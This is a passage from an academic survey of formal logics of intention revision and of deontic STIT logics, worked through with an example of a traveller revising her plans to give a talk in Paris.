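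The logic does not connect Ana's aim with her beliefs. The function f assigns her a problem, and no law links that problem to her belief that the talk is scheduled. When the organisers cancel the talk, the modeller has to assign her a new problem. The control constraint involves a supporting belief, that the outcome is within the agent's control, but the language has no belief operator to express it. Khaitovich and Özgün list belief and changes of intention over time among subjects for future work.

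Su and colleagues' logic includes beliefs, and in it Ana gives up a combined goal when she believes that part of the goal will fail. This captures the importance of the talk, but only because the modeller wrote the talk into the goal. Konolige and Pollack's links between means and ends would show that Ana takes the train in order to be in Paris, and is in Paris in order to speak. These links connect one intention to another, so they leave out the beliefs that gave her a reason to speak there.

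## Logics of revision: what happens to intentions when beliefs change

The conditions for dropping an intention in the earlier logics apply to one intention at a time. They do not cover cases where a new belief leaves each of an agent's intentions possible but not all of them together. Suppose Ana intends to buy a train ticket and to book a hotel room, and then learns that she can afford only one. Under Rao and Georgeff's strong realism, she cannot intend both. But if she is single-minded, she must keep both intentions, since she can still fulfil either one. The axioms then contradict each other, and they do not determine which intention she should drop. Belief revision theory deals with a similar problem for beliefs, and several researchers have extended it to intentions.

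### Rational belief revision

When Ana learns something that contradicts her beliefs, she has to give some of them up, and consistency alone does not determine which. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions, now called the AGM postulates, on how a rational agent may do this. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated them in 1991 as six postulates for beliefs that a single formula can express. Under these postulates, the agent comes to believe the news. If the news is consistent with its old beliefs, it adds the news and gives up nothing. Its new beliefs are consistent unless the news contradicts itself. Revising logically equivalent beliefs by logically equivalent news gives equivalent results. Together, the last two postulates require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q is consistent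 with the result of revising by p.

Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that a way of revising beliefs satisfies all six postulates exactly when it follows a plausibility ranking of all possible worlds, with those compatible with the agent's current beliefs at the top. After hearing news, the agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible worlds where the news is true. If flights run and the talk is on in the most plausible worlds with a rail strike, Ana keeps those two beliefs when she hears of the strike.

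### Beliefs and intentions in one database

*Towards a theory of intention revision* (2007), by Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge, was an early attempt to do something similar for intentions. As van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, the theory represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately, adds a module for practical reasoning, and revises intentions together with beliefs. It also distinguishes strong beliefs, which do not depend on what the agent intends, from weak beliefs, which presuppose that the agent will carry out its intentions. For example, Ana strongly believes that a train runs on Thursday, but only weakly believes that she will be in Paris that evening, because that belief depends on her own plan. Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010), in *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, continued this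 work by proposing postulates for revising beliefs, goals and intentions. According to van Zee and colleagues, neither theory connects its rules to a ranking of models in the way Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem does.

Yoav Shoham simplified the problem in 2009 by treating it as database management. A planner decides what to do and passes its decisions to a database, which stores beliefs and intentions and keeps them consistent. An intention is an action with a time attached, like a calendar entry. Shoham later developed the idea in Timeful, a calendar application that Google bought in 2015.

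Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham gave the first formal model of such a database in 2010. Their coherence condition required at least one possible course of events on which the preconditions of all the intended actions hold. This was too weak. If Ana spends nothing, she has enough money for the ticket on Wednesday and enough for the hotel on Thursday, so both preconditions hold on that course of events. But buying one might leave her unable to afford the other. Icard and Pacuit also helped develop the 2020 theory, which replaces this condition.

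### Preconditions as assumptions

In the 2020 theory, time runs in numbered steps, the agent performs exactly one action at each step, and the possible futures form a tree. Every action *a* has a precondition pre(*a*) and a postcondition post(*a*). Strong beliefs are about the whole tree, including what can happen and what must happen however the agent acts. Weak beliefs are those that follow from the strong beliefs together with the assumption that the agent performs its intended actions.

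The theory requires less belief about an action's preconditions than about its postconditions. If Ana intends to take the train, she weakly believes its postcondition, that she will be in Paris. She does not have to believe its precondition, that trains will run, but she must not believe that it is false. Van Zee and colleagues call such preconditions assumptions and describe an intention as "supported by the absence of certain beliefs". Cohen and Levesque's realism also required only the absence of a belief, but the 2020 theory ties this requirement to a particular action. A rumour of a strike leaves Ana's intention intact, whereas it would have made her drop the goal in Rao and Georgeff's logic and kept her from committing to the train in KARO.

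Coherence extends this requirement to the agent's whole plan. Since one action can destroy the precondition of a later one, the language includes preconditions for sequences of actions. Suppose an agent intends *a* at step 1 and *b* at step 3, and has no plans for step 2. The coherence formula is then:

Cohere = ◇₀ ⋁ₓ pre(a, x, b)₁

The agent's beliefs and intentions are coherent if its strong beliefs do not rule out a possible future, as seen from step 0, in which the precondition for doing *a*, then some action *x*, then *b* is met at step 1.

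The unspecified action *x* allows for partial plans, but the only way to fill a gap may be with an action the agent would never choose. Van Zee and colleagues imagine a household robot with enough money for food or cleaning equipment, but not both. It can coherently intend to buy both if it could rob a bank between the two purchases. If robbery is the only way to afford both, the robot then weakly believes that it will rob a bank, even though it never intended to. They suggest adding the strong belief that it will not rob a bank, or deleting the action from the model. Either change rules out the robbery by treating it as impossible rather than as something the robot should refuse to do.

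Separating strong from weak beliefs also solves the Little Nell problem. Dudley only weakly believes that Nell will be safe, and the planner uses only strong beliefs, so his confidence does not make him abandon the rescue. Thomason's Alex, whose friend has promised to bring the beer, strongly believes that there will be beer, because this does not depend on his own actions. The theory can therefore distinguish the two cases, which Rao and Georgeff's could not, but it makes no use of the difference. Alex's intention to buy beer remains coherent because he can still buy some.

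### Postulates for intentions

A revision takes in a new strong belief, a new intention, or both. The agent revises its strong beliefs first, following the AGM postulates and ignoring its intentions. This rules out wishful thinking, since intending something can never be evidence for it. The agent then revises its intentions in light of the new beliefs, according to five postulates:

| Postulate | Requirement |
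|---|---|
| P1 | The resulting intentions are coherent with the agent's beliefs |
| P2 | The agent adopts the new intention if it is coherent by itself, even at the cost of all the old ones |
| P3 | If the new intention is coherent with all the old ones together, the agent keeps them all |
| P4 | The agent adds nothing except the new intention |
| P5 | The agent could not have kept any more of its intentions and remained coherent |

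P3 is redundant because it follows from P4 and P5. P5 mostly determines the result when an agent learns something new but adopts no new intention, as in Ana's two cases.

The result of revision can depend on whether an agent takes in a new belief and a new intention together or one at a time. Van Zee and colleagues describe someone who plans to go to the dentist and then out to eat. He learns that he cannot eat after the dentist, and also decides to see a film at the time of the meal. If he takes in both at once, P5 requires him to keep the dentist appointment and add the film. If he takes in the belief first, he may give up the dentist to keep the meal. The film then replaces the meal, so he has given up the dentist unnecessarily.

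According to the main theorem, an operator satisfies the postulates exactly when its revised beliefs come from a plausibility ranking, as in Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem, and its revised intentions come from a selection function. This function takes the revised beliefs and the new intention and returns a set of intentions. The theorem covers only beliefs and intentions up to a chosen step, because time has no end in this logic and a single formula cannot in general express everything the agent believes.

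This explains the postulates for beliefs through the single idea that the agent moves to the most plausible worlds where the new information is true. It explains much less about intentions, because the selection function can be any function that meets five conditions, and those conditions restate P1 to P5.

### Ana's three-step plan

Suppose Ana intends to buy a train ticket on Wednesday, take the train on Thursday and give her talk on Friday. The postulates then give these results:

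| What Ana learns | Intentions she keeps |
|---|---|
| No trains run on Thursday, but she can afford a flight as well as the ticket | ticket, talk |
| No trains run on Thursday, and she cannot afford both the ticket and a flight | ticket or talk |
| The organisers have cancelled the talk | ticket, train |
| The same, with "the talk is on" entered as a precondition of taking the train | ticket |

The strike breaks the precondition of taking the train, so Ana must drop that intention. She keeps the intention to give the talk, because she could fly on Thursday instead. If flying is the only way left, she weakly believes that she will fly. But she does not yet intend to, and revising the database does not add that intention. Van Zee and colleagues deliberately left out goals, and they acknowledge that with goals an agent could replace an intention instead of only discarding it.

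P5 also requires Ana to keep her intention to buy a train ticket, because she can still buy one, even though it is now useless. If she cannot afford both the ticket and a flight, the postulates let her keep either the ticket or the talk. Van Zee and colleagues define one specific operator, which gives priority to the earliest intentions. Under this operator, Ana would buy a ticket for a train that will not run and give up the talk. The database does not record that she wanted the ticket so that she could take the train, and wanted to take the train so that she could get to the talk.

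The cancellation violates the precondition for giving the talk but none of the preconditions for the journey. Under P5, Ana must therefore buy the ticket and go to Paris.

An example from van Zee and colleagues suggests a way around this. The household robot intends to cook dinner on the assumption that friends are coming, and should drop the intention if it learns they are not. It could still cook without them, so the assumption concerns the dinner's purpose, not its feasibility. The logic allows such an assumption to be a precondition because, under its axiom, an action is possible if its precondition holds, but not necessarily impossible otherwise. The modeller can therefore enter "the talk is on" as a precondition of taking the train without making Ana believe that the cancellation will stop her from travelling.

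Ana now drops her plan to take the train, but she still has to buy the ticket unless the modeller adds the same precondition to buying it. If she also had a friend to see in Paris, the precondition would have to be "the talk is on or the friend is there". The modeller has to write these combinations by hand, as with Cohen and Levesque's escape condition. The method also does not preserve the distinction Castelfranchi and Paglieri draw between beliefs that motivate a goal and beliefs about the preconditions for pursuing it.

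A further technical problem is that Ana might respond to the cancellation by giving up her belief that the journey depends on the talk, and go to Paris anyway. Preconditions in this logic are basic propositions, so only this strong belief connects the precondition of the train to the talk. The cancellation contradicts her belief that the talk is on, and when new information contradicts old beliefs, the AGM postulates do not guarantee that any particular one of the others survives. To ensure that she keeps her belief in the dependence, the modeller has to rank worlds without it as less plausible than worlds where the organisers cancel.

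Ana passes the tiredness test because her intentions are a list of actions with times, and tiredness is not on the list. If being tired is a postcondition of taking the train, she weakly believes that she will be tired, but she does not intend to be.

### Unlikely plans and tied choices

The 2020 theory allows an agent to keep an intention that is almost certain to fail, because it requires only that success be possible. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, by Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, uses a probability threshold instead. Beliefs and intentions are coherent if, in some model of the beliefs, the agent has a way of acting that fulfils the intentions with a probability above a chosen value θ.

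In their example, Theo has $5 and wants to go to a concert by an obscure band. A ticket costs $5. If he goes to the ticket office, he has at least a 90% chance of getting to the concert, and if he stays at home, he has at most a 1% chance of receiving a free ticket in the post. He then decides to buy a $5 drink as well. With θ at 0, he can intend both, because he might receive the free ticket. With θ at 0.05, he cannot, and he may reasonably drop the concert. If he instead learns that the band has become famous, and that going to the ticket office now gives him only a 1% chance, the concert falls below the threshold even without the drink. Similarly, Ana could drop the train once she thought a strike 99% likely, without waiting until she was sure.

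The threshold does not help Ana choose between two equally feasible intentions. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, argue that a revision operator should not make such a choice arbitrarily. Suppose two agents each intend to do the same task, then form a joint intention that exactly one of them will do it. One of the original intentions must be dropped, but there is no reason to drop one rather than the other, so the operator returns both repaired sets of intentions as alternatives. The representation theorem for these operators uses an ordering of strategy profiles, which specify how every agent will act. The ordering reflects how close each profile comes to fulfilling the original intentions, and it can leave some profiles unranked against each other. These operators therefore apply minimal change directly to intentions, which the selection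 functions of 2020 did not do. An agent in Ana's position would be left with both options, the useless ticket and the talk, unless the ordering already ranked the talk higher.

With several agents, coherence can also depend on what others do. A system of intentions is weakly coherent if the agents could fulfil all of them by acting together. It is strongly coherent if each group can fulfil its own intentions whatever everyone else does. If the train drivers are among the agents and can strike, Ana's intention to arrive by train is at best weakly coherent, so strong coherence is too strict for most travel plans. Motamed and colleagues suggest an intermediate condition that lets each agent rely on the others to act on their own intentions, but leave it to future work.

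### Revising beliefs and desires as orderings

Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, bring desires back in. Their models have two orderings of the same worlds, one by plausibility and one by desirability. B(ψ|φ) means that ψ holds in all the most plausible worlds where φ holds, and G(ψ|φ) means the same for the most desirable ones. With E for "in some world", they define when ψ is an admissible intention given φ:

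AdmInt(ψ|φ) = G(ψ|φ) ∧ E(ψ ∧ φ) ∧ ¬B(ψ|φ)

The agent wants ψ in circumstances φ, ψ is possible there, and the agent does not believe that ψ already holds there. The agent intends ψ outright only if it has also adopted a plan, believes the plan's precondition holds, and believes the plan will bring about ψ.

This is stricter than treating preconditions as assumptions. When Ana hears of the strike, she no longer believes that the precondition for taking the train holds, so she can no longer plan to take it. Being in Paris remains an admissible intention, and becomes a full one again when she adopts a plan to fly. A rumour that merely left her unsure whether trains would run would have the same effect. The logic is more lenient about combinations of plans, because it checks each plan's precondition separately. Ana can plan to buy the ticket and to book the hotel even if she believes she cannot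 afford both.

The desirability ordering makes a difference to the cancellation. Consider Ana and the traveller who wants to be in Paris for the food, and suppose both would also like the talk to take place:

| Desirability | Ana | The other traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Best | talk on, in Paris | talk on, in Paris |
| Second | talk on, at home | talk off, in Paris |
| Third | talk off, at home | talk on, at home |
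| Worst | talk off, in Paris | talk off, at home |

Ana and the other traveller have the same most desirable world, so they have the same unconditional goals. But if the talk is cancelled, Ana would rather be at home and the other traveller would rather be in Paris. The orderings therefore represent this difference even before the organisers cancel, which two sets of accessible worlds could not do.

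Ana's response to the cancellation depends on how the modeller represents the news. If the news changes only the plausibility ordering, her most desirable world stays the same, and being in Paris remains a goal. But Souza and colleagues also describe a combined operation for an agent that should drop any intention to bring about the opposite of what it has just come to believe. This operation first moves the most desirable worlds where the news is true to the top of the desirability ordering, alongside those already there, and then revises the agent's beliefs. Ana's best worlds now include one where the talk is off and she is at home, so being in Paris is no longer true in all of them and stops being a goal. The other traveller keeps the goal, and so would Ana if she had a friend in Paris whom she wanted to see even without the talk. The operation gives the result the cancellation test requires,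 without the modeller having to change Ana's desires by hand after the news.

The modeller must supply the ordering beforehand. Souza and colleagues use Fenrong Liu's result that a ranked list of formulas can generate any such ordering. Ana's ordering comes from her wish that the talk takes place and her less important wish to be in Paris if and only if it does. Many agent programs store beliefs and desires as ranked formulas, so an operation on the orderings can be translated into a rule for updating the program.

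The logic handles the tiredness test badly because an agent can adopt a plan only if the plan's whole postcondition is an admissible intention. If the postcondition of taking the train is that Ana is in Paris and tired, she can plan to take the train only if she is tired in all her most desirable worlds. If she does plan to take it, and does not believe that she is already tired, she intends to be tired. The modeller can leave tiredness out of the postcondition, but then the logic no longer represents her as expecting to be tired.

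The ordering also does not distinguish between the ways a belief can support a goal. If Ana would rather stay at home when the fare triples or when the talk is cancelled, the ordering represents both preferences in the same way. It shows that her goal depends on both the fare and the talk, but not that the talk is her reason for going and the fare only a cost.

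## Epistemic and deontic logics of agency: what an agent ought to do given what it knows

Ana is going to Paris because she promised to give a talk there. The earlier logics represent this promise only through a desire or goal that the modeller gives her. Deontic logics of agency instead derive what she ought to do from the choices open to her and how good their outcomes are. In some of them, what she ought to do also depends on what she knows, so new information can create or remove an obligation.

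### Choices as sets of histories

STIT logic, which Nuel Belnap and his collaborators developed, starts from the branching tree of histories. For each agent, it divides the histories that pass through a moment into non-overlapping sets called the agent's choices, one for each thing the agent can do there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two definitions of "Ana sees to it that p". The simpler one is written [Ana]p and named after Brian Chellas. It makes the statement true on a history if p holds on every history in the same choice, which implies that Ana sees to it that two and two make four whatever she does. The deliberative definition excludes such cases by also requiring that p fail on some history through the moment.

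Suppose Ana decides whether to go to the station while the train drivers decide whether to strike, and there are no flights:

| | Drivers work | Drivers strike |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the station | she reaches Paris | she does not |
| Ana stays at home | she does not | she does not |

Each cell is a history, with Ana's choices as the rows and the drivers' choices as the columns. If she goes and the drivers work, she reaches Paris, but she does not see to it that she reaches Paris, because her choice to go also contains the history in which the drivers strike. She and the drivers see to it together. If she stays at home, she sees to it by herself that she does not reach Paris. STIT logics assume that every combination of simultaneous choices is possible, so no agent can remove another's options at the moment of choosing.

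### Horty's comparison of choices

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty gives each history a value. One might then say that an agent ought to do whatever it does in all the best histories. Horty rejects this because it gives bad advice about gambling. Suppose someone can bet on a coin that lands as she places the bet:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
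| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Do not bet | 5 | 5 |

In all the best histories she bets and wins. But it does not follow that she ought to bet, since she might equally well end up with nothing.

Horty therefore compares choices while holding fixed what everyone else does, counting nature as an agent. One choice is at least as good as another if, for each way the others might act, every history the first allows is at least as valuable as every history the second allows. The first dominates the second if it is at least as good as the second, but the second is not at least as good as the first. A choice is optimal if no other choice dominates it. When the agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that p exactly when every optimal choice guarantees p. In the coin example, no choice dominates another, so the agent has no obligation either to bet or to refrain.

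Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (2006), explain why the comparison must be made column by column. Suppose that exercise benefits rich and poor alike, but that being rich and lazy is better than being poor and fit. Some outcomes of laziness are then better than some outcomes of exercise. But comparing the rich with the rich and the poor with the poor shows that everyone has reason to exercise.

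But dominance is a demanding standard. Ana does much better by going to the station if the drivers work, but she wastes a morning if they strike. However small that loss is, going no longer dominates staying at home, so her promise does not oblige her to set out.

### Information that creates an obligation

In Horty's 2001 account, what an agent ought to do depends on the facts of the situation, whether or not the agent knows them. Pacuit and colleagues start from a case where this seems wrong. Uma is a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Treating him would be best, but nobody has told her about his illness. Pacuit and colleagues hold that she has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her.

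In their model, a global history is the sequence of all events. Uma's local history is the same sequence with a clock tick in place of each event she does not observe, so she can still tell how much time has passed. She cannot distinguish two global histories at a given time if her local history up to then is the same in both. She knows whatever is true in all the histories she cannot distinguish from the actual one.

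Ann's message gives Uma knowledge because of the protocol, which is Pacuit and colleagues' term for the set of histories that can occur. Uma does not see Sam vomiting, but she hears Ann say that he is. If Sam vomits before the message in every possible history that contains it, Uma now knows that he is ill. If the protocol also contained histories in which Ann lies, the message would not give Uma this knowledge.

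In this logic, an action is good if the agent performs it in all the best histories that continue from the present. An agent is obliged to perform an action if it can do so and knows that the action is good. Before Ann arrives, Sam is well in some of the histories Uma considers possible, so she does not know that treating him is good. Ann's message rules those histories out. Ann in turn is obliged to tell Uma, who cannot help without being told.

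Ignorance is not always an excuse. Pacuit and colleagues describe a hospital patient who is having a heart attack, and they hold that the hospital is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. A rule that made obligations depend only on what an agent knows would excuse a hospital that failed to notice the heart attack, so the hospital also needs an earlier obligation to monitor its patients.

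False beliefs are harder to handle. Uma is about to inject a patient with the drug that usually works best, not knowing that this patient is allergic to it. A nurse who knows about the allergy ought to tell her. Pacuit and colleagues say Uma's obligation to give the drug disappears when she learns of the allergy. But giving the drug was never good, so she could not have known that it was, and by the rule she never had the obligation. The same difficulty arose in KARO when Ana set off for the station unaware of a strike. Pacuit and colleagues therefore introduce default obligations, which rest on justified beliefs that further information can override.

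### Epistemic oughts and the hidden coin

In a variant of the earlier bet, the coin has already landed and is under a cup. If it shows heads, betting on heads dominates the other options, so on the 2001 account the bettor ought to bet on heads. Someone who had looked under the cup could reasonably say so. But the bettor cannot use this advice, because she cannot distinguish the moment where the coin shows heads from the one where it shows tails.

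When an agent bets on a coin without knowing which side it shows, asking which obligations she knows she has does not help. She ought to bet on whichever side the coin shows, and so she ought to win. She can work this out, so she knows that she ought to win, but she does not know which bet would win.

In *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019), Horty adds an ought that depends on what the agent can knowingly do. He compares ways of acting across all the moments the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The columns of the table now stand for two such moments, and again no option dominates another. The bettor therefore has no epistemic obligation to bet on heads or to win, even though betting on heads is in fact best.

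The original STIT models don't support this comparison, because a choice in them is a set of histories through one moment. Betting on heads when the coin shows heads and betting on heads when it shows tails are therefore two unrelated sets. Horty and Pacuit treat them as the same action by giving both the same label, an action type. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, accept that this solves Horty's puzzles about knowledge and obligation, but argue that it has major technical drawbacks and that types are unnecessary. Instead, the agent's knowledge can relate pairs of a moment and a history, which links the histories where she bets on heads at one moment to those where she bets on heads at the other. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, include both kinds of obligation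 in one logic, so the bettor can have an objective obligation to bet on heads without a subjective one.

### Knowingly doing and the guilty mind

A bettor who guesses correctly that a hidden coin shows heads sees to it that she wins, but not knowingly. Logicians write "i knowingly sees to it that p" as K_i[i]p, which means that agent i sees to it that p in every situation i cannot distinguish from the actual one. The bettor knowingly bets on heads, because she does that whichever side is up, but she wins only if the coin shows heads.

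Jan Broersen applied this idea to criminal law in *Deontic Epistemic Stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of Mens Rea* (2011). Mens rea, or "guilty mind", is the state of mind the law requires before it counts an act as a crime. American law distinguishes several modes, including acting knowingly and acting recklessly, and for some offences it imposes strict liability, which requires no guilty mind at all. Broersen's logic combines operators for agency, knowledge and obligation, and matches each mode with the violation of a different kind of obligation. Two simple examples are:

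- O¬[i]*harm*, which the agent violates by bringing about harm, whatever it knows;
- O¬K_i[i]*harm*, which the agent violates only by bringing about harm knowingly.

The law also distinguishes acting knowingly from acting purposely, or intentionally, and the tiredness test depends on the same distinction. If Ana is certain that her journey will tire her, she knowingly makes herself tired by taking it, but that is not her purpose. Knowledge operators can represent that she does this knowingly, but not whether it is her purpose, so a logic of purposeful action also needs an intention operator, like the one bdi-stit adds to STIT.

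How the two operators should be related is less clear. One natural principle is that whatever an agent does intentionally it also does knowingly, but not the other way round. Bratman's player of two video games is a counterexample, because she hits a difficult target intentionally without knowing, as she shoots, that she will hit it.

### Obligation as highest expected value

Dominance gives no answer in many cases where the right choice seems clear. Suppose the bettor receives 9 for not betting instead of 5. Betting on heads is still better if the coin shows heads, so not betting does not dominate it. Philosophers call a more serious version of this problem the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Rescuers can block either shaft against a flood, which saves all ten if they choose correctly and none otherwise. If they block neither shaft, nine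 miners survive. Blocking neither seems obviously right, but no option dominates another.

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2021) bases obligations on the agent's degrees of belief instead of its knowledge. An agent who thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft expects to save five by blocking one shaft and nine by blocking neither. On this account, a false belief can support an obligation.

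Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, obtains the same result for the miners with what he calls deontic action model logic. Every possible world has a number for its desirability. An agent at a decision point has at least two available actions, and each action leads to an updated set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The expected value of an action is the average desirability of these worlds, all counted as equally likely. The operator O_i(α|φ), "i ought to do α under the condition φ", is true if and only if:

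- the agent can do α, and φ holds afterwards;
- α has an expected value at least as high as every alternative.

In this logic, an agent always knows what it ought to do, because its obligations depend only on which worlds it considers possible. Cignarale's main result is that the logic is sound and complete, which he proves by rewriting each formula containing the obligation operator as one without it. As printed, his rewriting rule for negation appears too strong. It equates "i ought to do α under the condition ¬φ" with "i can do α, and it is not the case that i ought to do α under the condition φ". If i can do α but α is not among the best actions, the second statement is true and the first is false. Adding the requirement that α be among the best actions seems to repair the rule.

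Another difficulty is that two actions with equal expected values both count as obligatory. If the train and the plane are equally good, Ana ought to take the train and ought to take the plane. Cignarale accepts this as a case of the conflicting obligations familiar from deontic logic, but it would be more natural to say that she may take either.

The logic treats Uma's injection differently from the knowledge-based account. In Cignarale's version, Alice has to choose between a drug that almost always works unless the patient is allergic to it and a drug that works in 40% of cases. This patient is allergic, but Alice does not know that and considers an allergy as likely as not. The first drug therefore has an expected value of 50 and the second 40, so she ought to give the first. If she learns of the allergy, the first drug's value falls to 0 and she ought to give the second. Until then,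 she has a real obligation to give a drug that will not work, whereas Uma had only a default obligation on the account of Pacuit and colleagues.

Alice's colleague Bethany knows about the allergy, and Cignarale derives that she ought to tell Alice. But the worlds Bethany considers possible contain both of Alice's options, worth 0 and 40, so the average is 20 whether Bethany speaks or not. Only the condition attached to Bethany's obligation, that Alice ought to give the second drug and knows of the allergy, distinguishes telling Alice from staying silent. The model does not use what Alice knows to predict which drug she will give, so Bethany's expected value does not reflect the benefit of telling her.

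### Ten readings of "ought implies can"

According to an old principle, an agent ought to do only what it can do, but philosophers disagree about what "can" means here. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026), which dates from a 2020 conference, expresses ten readings in a single language. In the table, ◇p means that p is true on some history still open at the present moment, and *i* is Ana.

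| Reading of "can" | Formula | If Ana ought to be in Paris, then |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | Op → ¬O¬p | it is not also true that she ought not to be there |
| Actual possibility | Op → ◇p | she is there on some open history |
| Ability | Op → ◇[i]p | one of her choices guarantees it |
| Violability | Op → ◇¬p | she is not there on some open history |
| Refrainability | Op → ◇[i]¬[i]p | she can choose not to see to it |
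| Opportunity | Op → (◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | both outcomes are open |
| Ability and opportunity | Op → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇p ∧ ◇¬p) | she can guarantee it, and it is not inevitable |
| Control | Op → (◇[i]p ∧ ◇[i]¬p) | she can guarantee it and can guarantee the opposite |
| Normative possibility | Op → O◇p | it ought to be possible |
| Normative ability | Op → O◇[i]p | it ought to be that she can guarantee it |

Van Berkel and Lyon give each agent its own ideal worlds. They obtain sixteen proof systems by imposing different combinations of four conditions on these worlds. One condition is that every ideal world could still become actual. They prove each system sound and complete, then use them to compare readings of "ought implies can". The ability reading implies the logical and actual possibility readings, while the normative ability reading is independent of all three. The strongest system matches Horty's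 2001 logic, which implies the ability reading.

The results about violability are less informative. Under the usual definition of obligation, every logical truth is obligatory, but nobody can violate a logical truth. Van Berkel and Lyon therefore add to this definition the requirement that p could be false, which makes the violability reading true by definition. They acknowledge that this solution may seem ad hoc.

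Under the ability reading, if the drivers can strike and no flights run, Ana has no obligation to be in Paris, because none of her choices guarantees that she gets there. At most, she has an obligation to go to the station. Under the actual possibility reading, she can still have an obligation to be in Paris as long as a strike is not certain.

None of the ten readings requires the agent to know how to do what it ought to do. When the coin under the cup shows heads, one of the bettor's choices guarantees that she wins, and in this sense she is able to win. Horty's epistemic ought is stricter because it requires a way of acting that guarantees the result in every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one.

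### Duties that begin and end

A promise creates a duty that lasts for some time, and the recipient can end it. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine operators for agency and obligation with "at the next moment", written X, and "until". Their models, called interpreted systems, are sets of histories that run through numbered stages. At each stage, at least one of an agent's possible actions is allowed. O_i p is true if p holds whenever agent i performs an allowed action.

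Three of their axioms describe what an agent's duties are like:

- O_i p → ¬O_i¬p: an agent's duties do not contradict one another.
- O_i p → O_i[i]p: whatever ought to be the case for an agent, the agent ought to see to it.
- O_i p → □O_i p: nothing that anyone does at a moment changes what the agent ought to do at that same moment.

Rong and Ding prove that their axioms are sound and complete for these models. Earlier work had not settled this for the logic without obligations. They also prove that the logic is decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any formula is valid.

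They use the logic to formalise a theory of legal relations by the jurist Wesley Hohfeld. In Hohfeld's terms, the owner of a phone has a claim against others that they not sell it, and also a power to give up that claim by giving the phone away. Rong and Ding approximate a power to bring about p as ◇[i]Xp, which means that some choice of the agent guarantees p at the next moment. The organisers' power to release Ana is then:

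◇[*organisers*]X¬O_Ana[Ana]*travel*

By the third axiom, Ana's duty can change only at the moment after the organisers act.

Ana's promise itself is harder to express. Suppose that on Monday she promises to speak on Friday. The modeller could represent this as a duty to speak that she will have on Friday. But duties in this logic require ability, so she could escape the duty by staying at home on Thursday, which would leave her unable to speak on Friday. The modeller can prevent this by adding a duty on Thursday to see to it that she will be able to speak on Friday. The logic can express this added duty but does not derive it from the promise.

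### Releasing Ana from her promise

In this version of the cancellation test, the organisers cancel the talk and release Ana from her promise. The release changes the facts, whereas reading their message about it changes what she knows. Grossi et al. (2021) study both kinds of change in a logic of obligations that depend on what an agent knows, and treat each as a possible trigger for a change of obligation. To see how the accounts differ, suppose the outcomes have these values:

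| | Promise in force | Ana released |
|---|---|---|
| She travels | 10 | 4 |
| She stays at home | 0 | 6 |

The accounts then give her different obligations:

| Basis of the obligation | In force, and she knows it | Released, but she has not heard | Released, and she has heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts (Horty 2001) | travel | stay | stay |
| Knowledge (Pacuit and colleagues; Horty 2019) | travel | neither | stay |
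| Expected value (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen; Cignarale) | travel | travel | stay |
| Allowed actions (Rong and Ding) | travel | neither | neither |

The accounts differ most clearly in the middle column. If Ana has not seen the message, she packs her bag, and she seems to be doing what she should, given what she believes. Only the expected-value accounts agree. If she thinks it more than one-sixth likely that the promise is still in force, she expects a better result from travelling. On Cignarale's account, she treats the two possibilities as equally likely, so travelling scores 7 and staying at home scores 3. On the knowledge-based accounts, she has no obligation, because she cannot know that travelling is best when it is not.

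On all the accounts, she has no obligation to travel once she has read the message. But on those that rank outcomes by value, she is then obliged to stay at home, only because the journey would waste effort. Rong and Ding's logic can permit both options, which is closer to what people mean when they say someone has released them from a promise.

If Ana also has a friend to see in Paris, the modeller can raise the value of travelling after the release from 4 to 8, and she then ought to go. The number does not show why the journey is worthwhile, which is also a weakness of the desirability ordering in Souza and colleagues' logic. In Rong and Ding's logic, a promise to the friend would be a separate reason for the duty to travel, but their operator records only who has a duty, not to whom. They considered adding a second index for the person owed the duty, but left it out because they had no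 principle for combining duties to different people into an overall duty. With that index, the logic could express that the organisers have cancelled Ana's duty to them but not her duty to her friend.

These logics show how a belief can support an obligation. Their definitions determine whether the obligation remains if Uma no longer knows that Sam is ill, or if Ana no longer believes that the promise is in force. But an agent can have an obligation without adopting it as a goal. Ana can know that she ought to travel and still decide to stay in bed. Her decision doesn't count as a mistake in her beliefs under any of these logics, and none of them requires her to want what she ought to do.

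They also do not show why she adopts the goal, if she does. She may be going to Paris because she promised, or because she was looking forward to the trip and the promise gave her an excuse. The release would keep her at home only in the first case. To predict what she will do, a logic would need rules that derive goals from obligations and a way to resolve conflicts between obligations and desires.

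## BOID: rules that turn beliefs, desires and obligations into goals

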